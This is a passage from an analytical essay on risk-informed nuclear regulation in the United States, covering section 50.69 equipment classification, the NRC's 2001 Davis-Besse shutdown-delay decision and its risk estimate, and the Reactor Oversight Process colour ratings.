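The South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors, tried this kind of sorting. In March 1996 its owner asked to relax quality assurance for safety-related parts that mattered little to risk. The NRC approved the plan in November 1997, but the savings were disappointing. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), a replacement part that no longer needed the full quality checks still had to meet separate rules on earthquakes, harsh environments and engineering codes. Those rules also depended on the old classification, so relaxing only the quality assurance rules achieved little.

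In July 1999 the owner asked for exemptions from many of these rules at once. The NRC granted most of them in August 2001, more than five years after the first request. The NRC (2001) required the owner to write its methods for sorting and looking after equipment into the plant's safety analysis report. The owner could change these methods without permission only if the change did not make them less effective, and it had to report each such change within 60 days.

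The agency refused exemptions from four of the general design criteria. It held that even parts of low significance needed suitable standards, a quality programme, records and some confidence that they would work. South Texas could accept less assurance about these parts, but still had to treat them as having a safety function.

The old classification made some parts far more expensive. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for §50.69*, South Texas was quoted $34,000 for a pair of safety-related flow guides and $842 for an identical commercial pair. At Surry, a 3-inch gate valve cost $7,000 as a safety-related part and $130 as an ordinary one. But these comparisons exaggerate what the new approach could save, because utilities could already buy some commercial parts and qualify them for safety use themselves. For the Surry valve this cost $800, so about 90% of the possible saving was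 available without changing the valve's classification.

### Four classes instead of two

South Texas had shown the idea could work, but exempting plants one at a time was slow. In 2004 the NRC issued a general rule, section 50.69, for any utility that wanted to use the approach. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* keeps the old legal class and adds a second test of whether the equipment has a function whose loss could significantly worsen defence in depth, safety margins or risk. The examples below are illustrative, since each plant sorts its own equipment.

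| | Significant for safety | Of low significance |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-related** | RISC-1, such as an emergency pump. Existing requirements stay. | RISC-3, such as a small drain valve. The utility may replace many special requirements with lighter measures. |
| **Not safety-related** | RISC-2, such as a relief valve like the one at Three Mile Island. The utility must check that its care of the part supports the assumed performance, monitor the part and report serious failures. | RISC-4, such as ordinary lighting. The rule adds no special requirements. |

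"RISC" stands for risk-informed safety class. The lighter measures mainly relax "special treatment" requirements, which include documentation, staff qualifications and independent checks. The NRC had often introduced such requirements because nobody could test a part directly under accident conditions. A safety-related part of low significance must still be able to do its job in an accident, and the utility must still inspect it, test it and correct faults. The rule does not let a utility remove equipment that the design requires.

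A panel decides on the classes. It must include expertise in PRA, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and systems engineering. The PRA must cover at least accidents that begin inside the plant at full power, and independent experts must have reviewed it. The panel can use other methods for other hazards and for periods when the reactor is shut down. The utility must review the results at least once every two refuelling outages.

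For the Three Mile Island problem, the most important requirement is that a utility sort a whole system at a time. If it could pick out single parts, it could repeat the old mistake even with better mathematics. Suppose that once in 100 years a plant needs at least one of two valves to work, and each valve fails once in 100 demands. If their failures are unrelated and losing both damages the core, the pair causes one accident per million reactor-years. Tripling one valve's failure rate through lighter treatment adds 2 accidents per million reactor-years, but tripling both valves' rates adds 8, because the pair then fails nine times as often. Each valve looks less important than it is because the analyst assumes the other is still in good condition. The rule therefore also requires the utility to show that the combined increase in risk from all the lighter treatment is small, and to consider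 causes that could disable several parts together.

Pipes raise a similar problem. An analyst might class a pipe as unimportant because it rarely breaks, and the utility might then inspect it less, so that it breaks more often. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (2025) describes how utilities using section 50.69 avoid this by assuming that the pipe has already broken and estimating how likely core damage would then be. The pipe's good record therefore cannot justify classing it as unimportant.

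The same evaluation covers a simpler method from EPRI, in which 10 of the 12 criteria are general descriptions or lists of equipment that always counts as significant. Only one criterion uses the plant's own risk figures. Lists save work and reduce the influence of a poor PRA, but they bring back some of the rigidity that sorting by risk was meant to remove.

### Rules that set a result

Section 50.69 changes how much care a part needs. The NRC has also changed some rules to depend on how well equipment performs.

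The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Maintenance Rule of 1991 is the broadest example. Kadambi, Wallace and colleagues explain in *Risk-informed, performance-based safety* that earlier rules dictated which equipment had to be in service, how long it could be out of service and when it had to be tested. These rules encouraged good performance but did not explicitly require or confirm it. The Maintenance Rule requires utilities to monitor whether their maintenance is working and to assess the risk of taking equipment out of service before they do so.

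The rule applies to more than safety-related equipment. According to the NRC, it also covers equipment that plants rely on in accidents or use in their emergency procedures, and equipment whose failure could trigger a reactor shutdown or disable a safety system. The rule would have covered the water purifiers that probably started the Three Mile Island accident, because their failure could shut down the reactor.

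A utility must also balance reliability against the time equipment is out of service for maintenance. Suppose a standby pump has one three-day overhaul a year and fails 2% of the times it is called on. The overhaul takes it out of service 0.8% of the time, so it is unavailable when needed about 2.8% of the time. Overhauling it every three months might cut the failure rate to 1%, but the pump would be out of service 3.3% of the time, raising its total unavailability to about 4.3%. A plant that fully complied with a prescriptive rule requiring four overhauls a year would therefore make this pump less dependable.

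The other example is the testing of containment buildings for leaks. Option A, the older version of the rule, sets a fixed schedule of three tests of the whole building every ten years. Option B, which the NRC added in 1995, lets a plant with good results test less often, at first as rarely as once every ten years. The plant must still meet a numerical limit on leakage, but its record determines how often it has to prove that it does.

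The disadvantage is that a new leak can last longer before anyone finds it. If leaks begin at random times and only the whole-building test can reveal them, the average delay rises from about 20 months to five years. Separate tests of valves and seals catch many leaks sooner. But a good past record becomes weaker evidence as a building ages and the tests become rarer.

### What "reasonable confidence" means

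Performance-based wording can hide a disagreement about what counts as proof. For safety-related equipment of low significance, section 50.69 requires "reasonable confidence" that it will work in an accident. When the NRC proposed the rule in 2003, some industry commenters thought that running a pump or moving a valve would be enough. The NRC replied that experience had shown otherwise. A valve that opens easily under normal conditions may not open against the pressure and flow of an accident.

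State officials and public interest groups wanted the NRC to set more detailed requirements and approve each plant's lighter measures in advance. The agency refused both requests and made the wording more performance-based than its draft. It reasoned that the parts were individually unimportant and that it would already have approved the sorting method. But it did add requirements for utilities to make the lighter measures consistent with the reliability assumed in the sorting, and to find and correct the causes of significant faults. These requirements are sensible, but they work only if the utility can detect declining reliability in parts that rarely have to operate.

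There was little good evidence on how much the special requirements had improved reliability. Some commenters cited a study that found similar failure rates in commercial and safety-related parts, but the NRC had not reviewed the study and declined to draw broad conclusions from it. It therefore remained unclear whether relaxing the requirements would leave reliability unchanged or lead to many more failures across hundreds of parts.

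### Uneven risk assessments

A company can sort a plant's equipment by risk only as accurately as its probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) describes the plant. In April 1995 the NRC's commissioners recognised that the plant examinations companies had just completed were not a complete basis for regulatory decisions. Four years later, GAO told Congress that neither the NRC nor the industry had a standard for the quality or scope of a PRA.

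GAO also found a more basic fault, confirmed by NRC inspections of 26 plants, which was that some utilities did not have accurate records of their own plants' designs. NRC took enforcement action at five plants, and the owner of one of them, D.C. Cook in Michigan, shut it down because of the findings. Even a careful PRA could misrepresent a plant if the analyst worked from wrong drawings.

The position later improved. By 2018 the NRC had endorsed an industry standard covering accidents at full power, including those caused by external hazards, but standards for reactors that are shut down were still being developed. If a hazard could affect a decision and an endorsed standard exists for it, the utility must use a PRA that meets that standard. Kadambi and colleagues, who favour the risk-informed approach, warn that PRAs have also become more expensive, sometimes because of extra detail that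 reveals little about risk.

### Voluntary adoption

In 1998 the NRC's staff recommended making risk-informed rules voluntary for utilities. They argued that it would be very difficult to show that mandatory rules would increase safety, and that a mandate might suggest existing plants were unsafe. According to GAO, the commissioners worried that a voluntary approach would create two classes of plant under two sets of regulations. The commission accepted that result in section 50.69.

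A voluntary rule attracts the plants that expect to save money. Westinghouse reactor owners estimated that section 50.69 would cost $2.4 million at a single-reactor site and save $1.1 million a year, so it would pay for itself in just over two years. They estimated possible savings of more than $500 million across 48 plants. The NRC based its cost estimate on only four applications, one a year. Even that proved optimistic, because the NRC did not approve the pilot plant, Vogtle in Georgia, until December 2014, ten years after the rule. It was still approving new users in 2025, including D.C. Cook.

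GAO had foreseen some of the reasons utilities hesitated. A plant near the end of its licence had little time to recover the cost, and every plant needed its own analysis because designs differed so much. Early sorting methods were also too cautious to help utilities much. In trials, one method for pipes and similar equipment classed almost all of it as highly significant.

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a rule that combines 17 measures, including wider use of risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive requirements, Power Magazine reported. Mike Franovich, an NRC research official, called regulating by exemptions "inherently inefficient", according to ANS's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. South Texas is a good example of that inefficiency.

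### Relief and added duties

Section 50.69 was supposed to correct the old classification in both directions, but the relief it offers is much more specific than the duties it adds. The rule lists 11 sets of requirements that a utility can drop or reduce for equipment of low safety significance. For significant equipment that was not classed as safety-related, the utility must check how it cares for the equipment, monitor performance and report serious failures. The rule does not require the full special treatment that safety-related equipment receives.

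The NRC's cost-benefit analysis has the same imbalance. It gives detailed figures for the savings from cheaper parts and less maintenance, but its only claim about safety is that attention to newly recognised equipment "may contribute to enhancing safety". At the plant GAO described, the owner found about 21 parts whose requirements could be relaxed for every one that deserved more attention.

That ratio does not show that the plant became less safe. Engineers had drawn up the old list cautiously, so correcting it would remove more components than it added, and 25 neglected high-risk components could easily matter more than 527 unimportant ones. To judge the effect on safety, a regulator would need to know whether the 25 became more reliable and whether the 527 began to fail more often. Utilities using section 50.69 have to monitor both kinds of equipment, so they should be collecting much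 of this information.

The incentives are a more serious concern. A utility that expects to find many neglected components and few opportunities for savings has the least financial reason to adopt the rule, although its plant may have the most to gain in safety. The Maintenance Rule reduces this problem because it is compulsory and already covers many of the same components. But the monitoring it requires may give little warning that a seldom-used component will fail when the plant needs it.

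## A risk estimate that went wrong: the Davis-Besse decision

In November 2001 the NRC had to decide whether to shut down Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977. The agency had no procedure for that kind of decision, so its staff used the guide for licence changes, Regulatory Guide 1.174, which sets out five principles and limits on added risk. A senior official later said this was really the first time the agency had applied its risk-informed process to an operational decision. The NRC let the plant run for seven more weeks. When the owner inspected the reactor, it found that acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the vessel that holds the core.

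### Seven more weeks

The lid, or vessel head, is a steel cap 18 feet across and about 6 inches thick. At Davis-Besse, 69 tubes called nozzles pass through it, most of them for the machinery that moves the control rods. The water below contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. A nozzle can crack along its length (an axial crack), which lets water leak out. It can also crack around its circumference (a circumferential crack), and if that crack goes far enough, the pressure can eject the nozzle and leave a hole through which the reactor loses its coolant.

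In 2001 circumferential cracks turned up at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. That August the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection required a shutdown. By late autumn only Davis-Besse and one other plant had not done the inspection, according to Ideastream's 2002 radio report *Regulating the NRC*. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March.

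The NRC's staff had good reason to expect leaks. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and three had circumferential cracks. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. The staff drafted an order to shut down the plant and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. At the end of the month, officials told FirstEnergy about the order and asked what the company could offer instead. It offered to lower the operating temperature from 605°F to 598°F, to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed, and to shut down by 16 February 2002. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official considered the measures "window dressing". The staff valued the extra operator, but learned after approving the delay that FirstEnergy meant to give the task to someone with other duties.

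On 7 March 2002 FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor head. Boric acid had corroded the head down to its stainless-steel lining. The lining was less than a third of an inch thick, bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. Engineers had not designed it to hold the reactor's pressure. If it had burst, only the emergency systems could have prevented the core from melting. The plant stayed shut for two years, and FirstEnergy spent about $640 million on the work and on replacement electricity.

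### The arithmetic

In 2004, GAO reconstructed the NRC's risk estimate with the help of three engineering professors, one of whom, Thomas Pigford, had sat on the Kemeny Commission. The estimate has only two inputs. The NRC put the chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a loss of coolant at 0.02 per year, or once in 50 years. It put the chance that such an accident would damage the core at 0.0027, or 1 in 370.

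0.02 × 0.0027 = 5.4 × 10⁻⁵

The estimated increase was 5.4 core-damaging accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. Under the guide, the NRC does not normally consider a change that adds more than 1 per 100,000, so the increase was more than five times the limit. It would also have roughly doubled the plant's existing core damage frequency.

The delay, however, was 47 days, or about 0.13 of a year. Multiplying by 0.13 gives a probability of 7 in a million for the whole delay, but the NRC's figure was 5 in a million. GAO's report gives two explanations. According to a footnote, the NRC treated seven weeks as a tenth of a year, which gave 5.4 in a million, and then reduced this to 5.0 "to account for uncertainties". According to the consultants' appendix, it used 0.13, got 7.0 and rounded that to 5.0. Lowering a risk estimate because it is uncertain makes little sense, since uncertainty is normally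 a reason for caution. The difference did not affect the result, because both 5 and 7 fall within the guide's middle range of 1 to 10 in a million.

### A yearly rate or an average

GAO compared the yearly rate with the guide's limit and concluded that the risk was too high. In its reply, the NRC (2004) called that rate "an intermediate step". The rate applied to a plant that ran for a whole year without an inspection, which nobody was considering. Using it without accounting for the length of the delay would make seven weeks look as dangerous as a year. The NRC had therefore averaged the risk from those seven weeks over a full year, assuming no risk for the rest of the year. The result was about 5 in a million, which the NRC regarded as acceptable.

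GAO's consultants compared this to a driver who does 100 miles per hour a tenth of the time, keeps the car in the garage otherwise, and claims an average speed of 10. If the NRC had averaged over ten years instead of one, the 7 in a million would have become 0.7 in a million and fallen into the lowest range. GAO found no sign that anyone at the NRC had used the one-year average before February 2004, when the agency was already defending its estimate.

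A short exposure is less dangerous than a long one, as the NRC said, but the probability for the whole delay already reflects that without any averaging. The guide, however, has no limit for a one-off probability, because it was written for lasting changes. A different NRC guide, for equipment temporarily out of service, has a suggested limit of 0.5 in a million, and the probability for the delay was fourteen times that. The NRC replied that this limit was meant for very high risks lasting a few hours. Under industry guidelines, the delay would have been acceptable only with further steps to assess or manage the risk.

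Steven Long, a senior NRC risk analyst who had wanted the agency to issue the order, noticed a simpler flaw. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long, 2003), he told the commissioners that the risk had begun before 1 January. The same method, applied to the 150 days between the NRC's request and 31 December, gives about 22 in a million, more than twice the limit. The NRC could hardly justify waiting until February with a method that would have ruled out waiting until December. Even counting from 1 January, FirstEnergy's preferred date of 31 March comes to 13 in a million, which is over the limit, while 16 February is within it.

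The result was just as sensitive to the first input. FirstEnergy had estimated the chance of a nozzle failure at 0.00258 per year. The NRC's staff used the company's figures for crack growth but gave less credit to its inspections, and got 0.034. An NRC analyst then lowered this to 0.02 to reflect a "best estimate". The table shows the effect of each estimate, using 0.0027 for core damage throughout.

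| Estimated chance of a nozzle failure per year | Core damage per million reactor-years | Probability of core damage in 47 days, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00258 (FirstEnergy) | 7 | 0.9 |
| 0.02 (NRC, after adjustment) | 54 | 7 |
| 0.034 (NRC, before adjustment) | 92 | 12 |

Under the NRC's own way of applying the guide, one input put the delay in the lowest range, another in the middle range and the third in the unacceptable range. The consultants interviewed about a dozen people who had worked on the case. Some of them traced the NRC's figure to a national laboratory, others to FirstEnergy or outside contractors.

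### What the model left out

The NRC's model covered only accidents in which a circumferential crack ejects a nozzle. It left out axial cracks, which are less likely to break a nozzle but were probably the main source of the leak that corroded the head.

The risk estimate also ignored corrosion. The NRC staff believed that water escaping at about 600°F would flash into steam and leave a dry, harmless powder of boric acid. GAO's consultants explained that as the water evaporates, the acid becomes more concentrated in the remaining liquid, some of which can reach the steel. Tests had shown that boric acid dripping onto hot steel could remove about 4 inches a year, and the Electric Power Research Institute had published such results in 1998. An NRC official said the staff had not considered them because the institute had not "submitted" the report. The institute pointed out that the NRC charges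 a fee for submissions.

Some NRC staff had thought of corrosion much earlier. In an internal memo of December 1994, they recognised that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, but noted analyses showing that this would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength. The agency concluded that cracking was not a short-term problem. FirstEnergy later found that the worst nozzle had probably leaked for six to eight years, so the estimate was not far off. The NRC's mistake was to set aside a slow problem without arranging to check on it later.

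Even the part of the model covering ejected nozzles was incomplete. FirstEnergy had left out the four nozzles at the centre of the head because its contractor did not think they could develop circumferential cracks. The inspection found axial cracks through the walls of three of those four, and a circumferential crack in one of them.

The NRC also did not calculate how uncertain its estimate was. Staff later told the consultants, without giving a basis, that they believed such results were accurate "to within a factor of 2 or 3". If the true figure could have been twice the estimated 7 in a million, the estimate could not show whether the risk from the delay was within the limit of 10 in a million.

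The NRC defended its staff by arguing that a risk assessment assumes the company has provided complete and accurate information. FirstEnergy's answers had been inconsistent with what an NRC task force later found. Staff thought workers had cleaned old acid deposits off the head, and leaks at the six similar reactors had not corroded their heads. These are fair reasons for not expecting such a large hole, but they do not explain why the model gave corrosion no probability. In 2000 a plant engineer had also shown the NRC's resident inspector a photograph of rust-coloured streaks on the head, but the inspector did not realise what they meant and did not pass the information on. Headquarters apparently never contacted him before the decision.

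The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated that the plant's probability of core damage over the year before the discovery had been 6 in 1,000 higher than normal. That figure covers the damaged head and two other defects, which could have let debris block the sump that supplies recirculated cooling water and damage the high-pressure pumps. The damaged head alone added more than 1 in 10,000, at least about twice the NRC's original yearly rate.

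In 2003, some at the NRC argued that the old estimate for ejected nozzles had not been far off, since the new one was only about twice as high. Long answered that the two could not be compared, which would mean they were close mostly by luck. The later estimate drew on the leaks that the inspection had revealed, while the earlier one had omitted the nozzles that caused the trouble.

### How the plant came to meet the principles

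In mid-September 2001 the staff concluded that Davis-Besse satisfied only the first of the guide's five principles, compliance with current regulations. According to GAO, slides from briefings on 29 and 30 November recorded that the plant probably did not meet even that principle and did not meet the fifth, on monitoring. On 4 December the NRC formally accepted the February date.

GAO found no record of how the staff's view had changed or of the meeting at which the NRC made its decision, though NRC guidance required records of both. The NRC wrote its explanation a year later, after the task force had pointed out the gap. NRC officials told GAO that they used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year.

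In its 2004 reply, the NRC denied that staff had thought the plant was breaking the regulations, and explained why it considered four of the principles met. It said that FirstEnergy's inspections had followed the engineering code and that all three barriers against a release of radiation were "intact and reliable". It added that even the largest circumferential cracks found at other reactors had left a considerable margin before failure, and that the added risk was within the guide's limits. The NRC considered the fifth principle irrelevant to a delay of about six weeks.

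The first two reasons are weak. The code did not require inspectors to remove the insulation above the head, so a company could comply without seeing every nozzle. The NRC had acted because it considered those inspections inadequate, yet it counted compliance with them in the plant's favour. The Kemeny Commission had criticised similar reasoning in 1979. The vessel head is also part of one of the three barriers, and the staff believed the head was probably leaking.

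### Money and a show of hands

The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, reported in December 2002 that the NRC had allowed the delay largely because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the NRC appeared to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant.

NRC chairman Meserve (2003), replying for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, called most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that the staff had considered costs only after agreeing unanimously that no significant safety concern stood in the way. The request of August 2001 had expressly allowed companies to justify a later date. The cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted, and none was an immediate hazard. He called blaming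 the staff for corrosion they had not known about "Monday-morning quarterbacking", but conceded that they should have documented the decision sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's proposed measures.

Meserve was right about the cracks, but the staff had been asked to judge whether the plant was safe to run, and cracks were only part of that. The unanimity is also less impressive than it sounds. On 28 November Brian Sheron, the official who led the decision, asked a meeting of managers and technical staff whether they could accept letting the plant run until 16 February. Three of the staff objected. He then asked whether anyone thought it was unsafe to run the plant until that date, and nobody did. Long, one of the three, recalled that managers outnumbered technical reviewers in the room and that the reviewers had favoured the order. On the second question, he had agreed only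 that a nozzle was unlikely to fail by February, and he did not think this meant there was no significant safety concern. By the NRC's figures, the chance of a nozzle failure during the delay was about 1 in 400.

The evidence about money is harder to judge. An official in the Inspector General's office told ENR, a construction trade magazine, that the investigators had not concluded that staff gave too much weight to finances or sacrificed safety. Many readers would take the original finding as a much more serious charge than that. GAO found nothing in the records to support or refute the finding, but several NRC staff told GAO's consultants about pressure from the industry, Congress and the commissioners to keep plants running. A regulator may legitimately consider costs, and reducing unnecessary burdens was one of the NRC's official goals. But nobody produced a cost-benefit analysis, so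 outsiders cannot tell how much costs influenced the decision.

### Who had to prove what

The NRC's deadline was easy to attack. Sheron told the consultants that it could as easily have been 28 February or 31 March as 31 December. According to Long, the agency had picked 31 December mainly because few contractors could do the inspections and some plants already planned to shut down before then. When FirstEnergy challenged the date, NRC staff felt that they now had to show why the plant would be dangerous on 1 January, instead of the company having to show why it would be safe.

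The licence prohibited any leak through the vessel head. But NRC managers believed they could not cite this rule without direct proof of a leak, which nobody could get without shutting down the plant. GAO called this a Catch-22. The NRC and Meserve answered that the draft order was based on a possible hazard rather than a proven violation, and that no lawyer had objected to it. If so, the agency had the authority to close the plant but chose not to.

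Long thought that managers had applied the wrong legal test. An order to inspect is a demand for information, so requiring the information first is circular. He also found it ironic that managers would not infer from leaks at other plants that Davis-Besse was probably leaking, yet accepted a risk model that relied on data from other plants and laboratories. The inspection would have supplied the data the model needed, but the unreliable model made the inspection look less urgent.

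The guide does not rank the five principles or specify how much weight to give a risk estimate, so officials were free to resolve such conflicts as they saw fit. Some told GAO that they had relied largely on the estimate, while one had ignored it. Sheron called the estimate a "calibration point" that would have mattered only if it had been wildly extreme. The NRC called combining risk estimates with engineering judgment a strength, and rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance on shutdowns. Some discretion is unavoidable when a problem is new, but officials could at least have recorded which considerations were decisive. With a default in favour of inspecting, they would also have known what to do when the estimate was too poor to help.

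Long had helped to introduce risk analysis at the NRC over 16 years, but he wanted the agency to keep its older procedures for cases where risk estimates were unreliable.

### Whether a fixed inspection rule would have done better

Fixed rules already applied to Davis-Besse, and they had not worked. The inspection code let FirstEnergy leave the insulation in place. The licence allowed up to 1 gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, and the company later estimated that the worst nozzle had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of that limit. The ban on any leak through the vessel was strict enough, but nobody could detect a violation while the plant was running.

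NRC's *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, by the consultant K. N. Fleming, treats the case as a greater embarrassment for the older, deterministic approach than for risk analysis, because engineers using that approach had dismissed corrosion for years and the risk model relied on their assumptions. Fleming also thought that a corrected estimate, though very uncertain, would probably still have shown little added risk from a few weeks' delay, because the corrosion had been going on for at least four years. The 47-day delay was about 3% of four years. The NRC also pointed out that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion.

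This is a good argument against treating the missed deadline as the main failure, but a less convincing defence of the delay, because the cavity was at its largest in those last weeks and nobody knew how much pressure the lining could bear. The reactor operated at 2,185 pounds per square inch. FirstEnergy's contractor later calculated that the lining would hold at more than 5,000, but two Oak Ridge National Laboratory tests on a spare vessel head with a similar cavity produced ruptures at 2,000 and 2,700.

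France had a better fixed rule. After a nozzle cracked there in 1991, the French regulator required extensive inspections at every refuelling, with the insulation removed, and more frequent ones if any cracks appeared. According to Fleming, the French authorities did not trust the crack-growth models the Americans relied on. Under the French rule, FirstEnergy would have had to examine the bare head by the spring of 2000 at the latest, when the rust was already visible. The rule would have worked even though the staff misunderstood corrosion, because it required someone to inspect the head.

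The inspections were so expensive that French plant owners decided to replace their vessel heads instead. A regulator could not reasonably impose rules like that for every hazard it suspects, as the build-up of American requirements after Three Mile Island shows. Risk estimates can help it choose which parts need such a rule. It can then set the inspection and the date, and let a company postpone only if the company has direct evidence about the condition of its own plant. After Davis-Besse, the NRC moved towards fixed requirements for vessel heads. From February 2003 it required owners to examine them more extensively, as a temporary measure until it could revise the permanent inspection rules.

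## Overseeing operating plants by results, and whether they became safer

When FirstEnergy found the hole in the reactor head at Davis-Besse in March 2002, the NRC's inspectors had rated the plant green, the best of four colours, in every area. The ratings came from the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC piloted in 1999 and extended to all plants in April 2000. It replaced the older management grades, which, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), had a reputation for being inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque. The new ratings were supposed to depend on measured performance and estimated risk, and much less on officials' opinions of a company's managers.

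### How a plant gets its rating

The NRC's *ROP Framework* divides a plant's performance into seven "cornerstones". Four concern reactor safety: preventing the upsets that start accidents, keeping the systems that respond to them working, keeping the barriers around the fuel intact, and preparing for emergencies. Two cover radiation doses to workers and the public in normal operation, and the seventh is security.

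The NRC uses performance indicators, which utilities calculate and report every quarter, and findings from its own inspectors, whose baseline programme covers every plant. Each indicator and finding gets a colour, from green through white and yellow to red. The NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone* sets the thresholds for the indicators, including these four.

| Indicator | White | Yellow | Red |
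|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation (about a year) | More than 3 | More than 6 | More than 25 |
| Coolant leakage from known sources, as a share of the licence limit | More than 50% | More than 100% | Not used |
| Emergency drill tasks done accurately and on time | Less than 90% | Less than 70% | Not used |
| Estimated addition to core damage frequency from a safety system's failures and time out of service | More than 1 in a million | More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in 10,000 |

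The NRC added the last of these in 2006. It combines a system's operating record with the plant's own PRA, so a pump failure counts for more at a plant that depends heavily on that pump. The NRC uses the same three steps for findings that affect the risk of core damage.

"Green" has two meanings, which has caused confusion. A green indicator means that the plant performed as expected, while a green finding means that an inspector found a problem of very low significance. At a 2006 hearing, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *A Review of the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2006), the subcommittee's chairman said a green finding meant that a plant had fully met its objectives. Another member pointed out that it meant a plant or an employee had failed to meet the NRC's standards.

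The NRC uses a table called the action matrix to decide how to respond to the colours. A plant with nothing worse than green is in column 1 and gets only the baseline inspections. Plants in columns 2 and 3 get extra scrutiny from the NRC's regional office, and the agency's headquarters becomes involved from column 4 (Lochbaum 2024, *Reactor Performance*). Column 5 means unacceptable performance. In mid-2006, 85 of the 103 operating reactors were in column 1, 11 in column 2, four in column 3, three in column 4 and none in column 5.

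This addresses one of the complaints utilities made in 1989. A company can work out in advance how the NRC will respond to a given result, and an inspector cannot threaten it with a vague bad grade. NRC commissioner Edward McGaffigan told the hearing that a plant's performance, not the subjective judgment of managers, determined its column in the matrix. The NRC could still depart from the matrix, and had done so nine times in about five years, seven of those times to inspect more.

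### A cracked fuel pipe and its colour

The V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina has backup diesel generators to supply power if the grid fails. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a pipe carrying fuel to one of them cracked in 2003, and that similar pipes cracked several times over the next two decades. In November 2022, a small leak grew during a 24-hour test. The NRC found that the owner, Dominion Energy, had not made the necessary repairs or design changes. In October 2023, the agency gave the finding a preliminary yellow rating.

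Dominion then showed that the generator could still have run for six hours in an emergency, according to AP's *South Carolina Nuclear Plant's Cracked Pipes Get Downgraded Warning From Nuclear Officials*. The NRC (2023) finalized the finding as white that December.

An example with invented numbers shows why six hours could matter so much. Suppose that a plant loses grid power once in 10 years, that its other generator fails once in 100 demands, and that crews fail to restore power in time to save the core in one of every 10 blackouts. Suppose also that the crack had left the first generator useless for four months. The added risk is

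0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 4/12 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁵

or 33 in a million, which is yellow. If the generator would have run for six hours before stopping, crews would have had six more hours to restore the grid. Suppose that they would then fail only once in 50 blackouts:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 4/12 ≈ 6.7 × 10⁻⁶

This is about 7 in a million, which is white. The pipe and the crack are the same in both calculations.

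The result depends as much on the four months as on the six hours. If the crack had disabled the generator for only one month, the first calculation would give 8 in a million, and the finding would have been white anyway. Over a full year it would give 100 in a million, the threshold for red. An analyst has to assume a date when a crack in a pipe became bad enough to stop a generator in an emergency, because nobody can observe it.

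Evidence about the actual machine can reasonably change the rating. But the owner usually knows the machine best and has a strong incentive to look for evidence that lowers the risk estimate, while few outsiders can look for evidence that would raise it. The calculation also leaves out that V.C. Summer's pipes had cracked repeatedly for 20 years and nobody had fixed the cause, which may be the most worrying fact about the plant. The colour reflects the danger from one fault over one period, so a company that neglects many small things can collect a long list of green findings.

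Final ratings worse than white are rare. David Lochbaum counted only seven yellow warnings from the NRC between 2009 and the V.C. Summer case, so it can matter a great deal which side of a threshold an estimate falls on.

### Indicators that are nearly always green

In the ten years to 2024, the average number of indicators worse than green was 86% lower than in the previous fifteen years. The NRC's staff take this as a sign of better performance, which is partly right. But an indicator that is green at almost every plant does little to help an inspector tell a good plant from a declining one.

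An indicator that counts unplanned shutdowns can miss deteriorating maintenance. If a sound reactor has one shutdown every two years on average, the chance that it has four or more in a year, enough to turn the indicator white, is about 0.2%. If its maintenance deteriorates until shutdowns are three times as frequent, that chance rises to only about 7%, so the indicator would probably stay green. Lowering the threshold to two shutdowns would raise the chance of detection to 44%, but the indicator would also turn white for 9% of sound reactors each year. Any count of rare events involves this trade-off between detection and false alarms.

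The leakage indicator could not have detected the problem at Davis-Besse either. It covers only leaks whose source the plant has identified, and nobody had identified the source of this one. The leak from the worst nozzle was also only 2.5% of the licence limit for unidentified leaks, while the indicator turns white at 50%.

Inspection findings have been more informative. GAO told the 2006 hearing that inspectors had made more than 4,000 findings in five years, of which about 97% were green and only 12 were yellow or red. But more than three-quarters of the country's reactors had received some oversight beyond the baseline over the same period, so the process was not passing every reactor.

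But the number of findings depends on the inspectors as well as the plant. The NRC's regions used to record very different numbers of green findings, and the gap was widest in 2013, when GAO reported on it. The main cause was the test for whether a problem is "more than minor" and so worth recording. After the NRC gave inspectors new guidance and training in 2015, the regions' numbers became more alike and the total fell. Between 2015 and 2020, findings that inspectors made themselves fell much more sharply than "self-revealed" ones, where the problem had already affected equipment or operations. If improvement at the plants were the only cause, the two kinds should have fallen at more similar rates.

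The one good example of an early warning is the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts. It was in column 4 from September 2015 until 2019 because of three white findings, which prompted the NRC to look more closely at the plant, and it never had a yellow or red finding. Remarks in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) used the case to oppose a proposal that only yellow or red findings should lead to more oversight. But one case is not enough to tell how many declining plants stay green, as Davis-Besse did.

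### Adding safety culture

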